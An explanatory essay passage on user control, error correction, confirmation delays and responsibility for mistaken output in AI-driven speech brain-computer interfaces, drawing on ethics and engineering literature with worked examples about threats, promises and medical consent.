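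Maslen and Rainey would give people who speak through a decoder more say over the process, even if that makes the system slower. Checking that the output matches what the user wanted to say, which they call semantic accuracy, works for a short phrase she has prepared. In conversation, though, people often start with a "hazy intention". A woman may know that she wants to disagree with her brother and find the words as she goes, so she has no finished sentence to compare with the screen. Movement is easier to judge, because someone who wants a cup can see whether the robotic arm fetched it and may not care what path it took, whereas speakers usually do care about the wording.

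A decoder can accurately reproduce a user's inner speech and still say something she didn't intend to say. Suppose that after a bad evening she silently practises telling her sister "I wish you'd never come", and the decoder speaks it. She hadn't decided to say it and may not believe it. Conversely, a system sometimes supplies words she didn't choose, and she finds that they put her point better than she would have.

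For Maslen and Rainey, the user owns a sentence if she would endorse it after critical reflection, knowing that the device had influenced it. She might endorse it because it fits her long-standing values and beliefs, or for other reasons.

Asking what the user would endorse seems better than counting matching words, but it is hard to apply. People partly learn what they think by hearing themselves speak, so a woman in a care home who hears "I'm quite happy here" in her own voice may begin to agree. She can allow for the device's influence only if she knows which words it supplied. A carer who judges what she would endorse from her past remarks will favour her old opinions. If she has changed her mind about the home, someone has to ask for her reasons.

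### Control over whether and what

*The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, a 2024 review by Odile van Stuijvenberg and colleagues, uses two terms from this debate. Executory control is control over whether and when the system outputs anything. Guidance control is control over what the system outputs and how, while the user is still producing that output.

Users can lose either kind of control in several ways. The language model may shape the sentence, or illness may make the user's signals unsteady. A hacker could take over the device, or a doctor could reprogram it remotely. The decoder may also misclassify other brain activity as speech. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, report that hearing someone talk can falsely activate a BCI.

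Most of the proposed safeguards provide executory control. Even reading a draft before the voice speaks it only lets the user accept or refuse it. To steer a sentence as it forms, the user would need continuous feedback, which requires very fast decoding. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suspect that such speed would require more prediction by the language model, which would take away some of the control the feedback was meant to give. The UC Davis synthesiser avoids this problem because it has no language model, but strangers misheard many of its words.

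### What the engineers recommend

*Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023) is by Narayan Sankaran, David Moses and colleagues, some of whom built the UCSF implants.

| Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|
| Put a separate speech detector before the decoder | The decoder doesn't run all the time, which is efficient and protects private thoughts |
| Decode signals for speech movements and sounds | These should be active when the user means to speak and quiet during private thought |
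| Offer a synthetic voice as well as text | Stress and intonation carry meaning |
| Reserve one very reliable signal for commands, preferably an attempted movement unrelated to speech | The user needs a way to confirm, correct or switch off when speech decoding fails |
| Let the user correct errors by picking alternatives, spelling or repeating | Decoded speech contains more errors than ordinary speech |
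| Let the user set the language model's weight and how far it adapts to past messages | Users of existing communication aids already customise theirs |
| Let the user trade speed for accuracy | Legal testimony requires more certainty than conversation |
| Design the system with its users | Laboratory tasks don't reveal the problems of daily use |

The second recommendation has held up least well. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues thought private speech was unlikely to show up in motor areas, but two years later Kunz and colleagues decoded some of it there. The other recommendations still seem sound, and Harrell's home system follows most of them. It doesn't let him set the language model's weight, but such a setting might not help him much, since few people could predict how a given number would affect a sentence. The software could instead rank the candidate sentences twice, once with a high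 weight and once with a low one, and show both top choices when they differ. For example, it could show "I want to live here" beside "I want to leave here".

Repetition helps only if the software combines the attempts. In the earlier example, the signals favoured "leave" by 3 to 1 and the language model favoured "live" by 8 to 1. Two independent attempts would raise the signals' odds to 9 to 1, just enough for "leave" to win at a weight of 1. The real gain would be smaller, because a decoder tends to repeat its mistakes. If the software treats the second attempt as a new sentence, it will probably print "live" again.

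### Six things a user must be able to do

| Operation | Signal the user needs | If gaze or movement is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Start decoding | An attempt to speak, an attempted hand movement or a silent password | Can still work, since all three signals come from the brain |
| Stop decoding | A look at a button or an attempted movement | A timeout can end the sentence, but the user still needs a way to switch off the detector |
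| Steer a sentence as it forms | Immediate feedback, then a change of emphasis or wording | Sound can replace the screen |
| Correct a finished sentence | A way to select a word and replace it | A brain-controlled cursor, or attempted code words that stand for letters |
| Cancel before others hear it | One reliable yes/no signal | The system should discard any sentence the user doesn't approve |
| Retract after others have heard it | A quick phrase such as "the decoder got that wrong" | An attempted movement can trigger the phrase |

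The third column works only if the brain still produces a usable signal for attempted movement. Designers can't count on that signal, because the man who spelled by changing a tone produced no consistent signal when researchers asked him to imagine moving. Losing gaze also does more harm than losing one button. Card and colleagues describe a gaze-controlled switch that turns on Harrell's brain-controlled cursor, so if his gaze failed while the cursor was off, he would apparently need a carer to reach his backup.

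A spoken "cancel" has a similar flaw, because it is most likely to fail on the days when the decoder makes the most mistakes.

### Error signals as an automatic undo

People's brains respond in a recognisable way when they notice a mistake, including a machine's. Researchers first studied these responses mainly with EEG, where they call them error-related potentials. *Errare machinale est*, a 2014 review, describes systems that detect the response and then block the wrong command, reverse it or recalibrate. The user doesn't have to issue a command to trigger the correction, which would suit someone who can produce few control signals. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* (Bevilacqua, Perdikis and Millán, 2020) examined experimentally whether such responses could be used to correct spelling errors while the user was busy controlling a speller through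 imagined movement.

Speech implants can pick up error signals too. In *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex*, Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (2025) found these signals in the area where the electrodes are already implanted, and used them to identify the decoder's errors with up to 86% accuracy. The activity also differed depending on whether the displayed word was wrong in sound or in meaning.

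An accuracy of 86% isn't enough for an automatic undo. Suppose the detector catches 86% of wrong words and wrongly flags 14% of right ones. In 1,000 words decoded with a 25% error rate, it would delete 215 wrong words and 105 right ones. With a 2.5% error rate, it would delete about 22 wrong words and 137 right ones. Under these assumptions, the undo removes more wrong words than right ones only if the decoder's error rate is above 14%, so it would hurt the users with the best decoders.

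Detectors can be more cautious. In recordings from two people who used implants to select targets on a screen, researchers detected 70% to 85% of errors and mistook at most 3% of successes for errors. Even at 3%, of every 1,000 words, a decoder as good as Harrell's would lose about 29 right ones and at most 21 wrong ones. The lost words might include the "not" in "I do not want it", which would reverse the user's meaning.

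In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) cut the cursor's speed to 30% when their classifier detected an error, instead of stopping or reversing it. A false alarm therefore delayed the user a little, whereas reversing the cursor could have made a wrong guess worse. They tested this live with three people with spinal cord injuries. One improved on every measure, another reached more targets without moving more directly, and the third, who already succeeded almost every time, improved on only some measures. The classifier needed recalibrating every day. It could detect a problem just before the cursor went astray, perhaps because the user already expected it.

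For speech, the equivalent would be to underline the doubtful word or briefly hold back the voice, and let the user decide. This could also make slower error signals useful. *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface* (2025) describes error activity recorded in people with epilepsy from the insula, a region deep in the brain. Gontier and colleagues think that method is too slow for a moving cursor because its classifier used activity from about a second after the error, but that delay would hardly matter for a sentence already waiting for approval.

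### Checking first or speaking at once

Maslen and Rainey compare speech decoders with predictive text. Someone typing on a phone sees a draft, can reject a correction, and sends nothing until they press a button. A decoder that speaks instantly offers no draft, so Maslen and Rainey ask for veto control, a command that stops the voice partway through.

A veto protects long sentences better than short ones. At Harrell's usual pace of about a word a second, a user who takes a second to notice an error and another to stop the voice will let about two more words through, enough to finish a three-word sentence. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues add that the user may already be attempting the next sentence by then, and may have to correct the first with an extra remark.

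Reviewing every sentence slows conversation. Speaking and processing a ten-word sentence takes about 13 seconds, so if Harrell spends three more reading and approving it, his listener waits about 16 seconds for the first sound. In a group, the subject may have changed by then.

Ethicists disagree about when the delay is acceptable. Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024), in *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, suggest that accuracy may matter more for simple practical messages, and speed and fluency more when people express opinions and feelings. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues think fast, less controlled speech may suit practical exchanges, such as getting dressed with a carer's help, while consent to a medical procedure calls for more control. The harm a mistake could do is a better guide than the type of message. A carer who brings the wrong shirt can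 fetch another, but a clumsy message of condolence is hard to put right. Ann's preference for an immediate voice with friends and a delay at work fits this.

### Three responses to unclear intentions

Suppose the decoder can't tell which of two sentences the user means. In a chat about films, they might be "I liked the first one" and "I liked the worst one". In a hospital, they might be "I do want the tube" and "I don't want the tube". At night, they might be "I can't read" and "I can't breathe".

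| Response | Films | Feeding tube | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output the best guess | Usually fine, though it may spoil a joke | Could lead to the wrong treatment | May print the likelier sentence and miss the urgent one |
| Ask the user | Slows the conversation | Best, if the choices include "neither" | Loses time if nobody is on the way |
| Stay silent | Friends may think he has nothing to add | Staff may take silence for agreement or confusion | Could be fatal |

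The software should guess only if the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm of a mistake, is smaller than the burden of asking. Suppose a question takes five seconds. If a guess about a film has a 73% chance of being right and a mistake takes ten seconds to fix, guessing wastes 2.7 seconds on average and is the better choice. With the feeding tube, even a 99% chance of being right would justify guessing only if a mistake were less bad than losing 500 seconds, or about eight minutes.

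Emergencies need a different rule, because the most likely sentence may not be the one to act on. If "I can't breathe" has a 30% probability, the system should call the carer before asking the user to confirm. A false alarm means only a short walk for the carer, but a carer woken by one every night will stop responding. Whenever the decoder withholds a sentence, the screen should show that the user tried to speak, so that nobody mistakes the silence for a choice.

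Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues propose letting users switch between settings for different situations. Software could detect the situation automatically, but that would add another guess about what the user wants.

### A threat, a promise and a consent

Maslen and Rainey argue that a user can be responsible for producing a remark without deserving blame for its content. Someone who forwards an insulting email without reading it may be careless, but he didn't write the insult. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues, citing Bublitz and others, write that in some cases there may be nobody to hold responsible, because the user's contribution is hard to separate from the decoder's and the decoder can't be blamed or made to pay.

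A man with a speech implant is quarrelling with his brother by phone. He tries to say "I'll call you", but the decoder says "I'll kill you", which differs by one vowel. He is certainly at fault if he heard the error and let it stand. He could also be blamed for letting the decoder speak instantly in a quarrel when he knew it made mistakes, but he didn't choose the word and couldn't have stopped so short a sentence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a speaker at least recklessly disregarded the risk of sounding threatening. Ordinary use of an imperfect implant shouldn't meet that standard, because its users could then hardly argue with anyone without risking prosecution.

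The maker is a better candidate for blame if it sold an instant voice with no way to stop it, or knew that the system often produced violent words by mistake. If it tested the system properly and warned its customers, the remark may simply be an accident.

If the man had only thought "I'll kill you" and the decoder spoke it, the words would be accurate, but he would not have threatened anyone. This would be a failure of executory control, and so mainly the maker's responsibility. If he meant to say it, he is as responsible as any other speaker. He could still blame the decoder, and the recordings might be the only evidence against him. They might also be the only evidence that could clear an innocent man, who would lose it by using privacy mode.

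A woman tries to offer her nephew "fifteen hundred pounds" towards a car, and the decoder prints "fifty hundred". She approves the message without noticing, and he pays a deposit. One reason to hold her to the promise is that he relied on a message she had approved. English and American courts usually judge agreements by what a reasonable person would have understood, but they make exceptions when the other side should have spotted a mistake. Her nephew should have asked, because "fifty hundred" is an odd way to say five thousand and he knows she uses a decoder. She owes him a prompt correction and perhaps some help with the deposit, but not £5,000. The maker shares the blame if it knew the decoder confused such numbers and didn't highlight them. If she rereads the message and decides to offer £5,000 after all, it counts as her promise, even though she first meant to offer less.

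If a patient tries to refuse a tube but his decoder prints "I do want the tube" and a surgeon operates, it would be perverse to blame the patient, since consent exists to protect him. The maker may be liable for a defective device, but the surgeon had the best chance to prevent the harm because she could have checked before acting. Maslen and Rainey accept that important decisions may require stricter checks than ownership of the speech does. The surgeon could ask the question in opposite forms, on two occasions, and have the patient confirm his answer with a signal that doesn't pass through the speech decoder. If he has no such signal, she could use the tests of a message's source described earlier.

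Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues warn that once a user has repeatedly confirmed a message, listeners should not keep refusing to accept it. A hospital that accepts a user's first "yes" to a treatment but questions every "no" would be choosing the treatment itself. It should decide how many times to check before it hears the answer, and use the same number for "yes" and "no".
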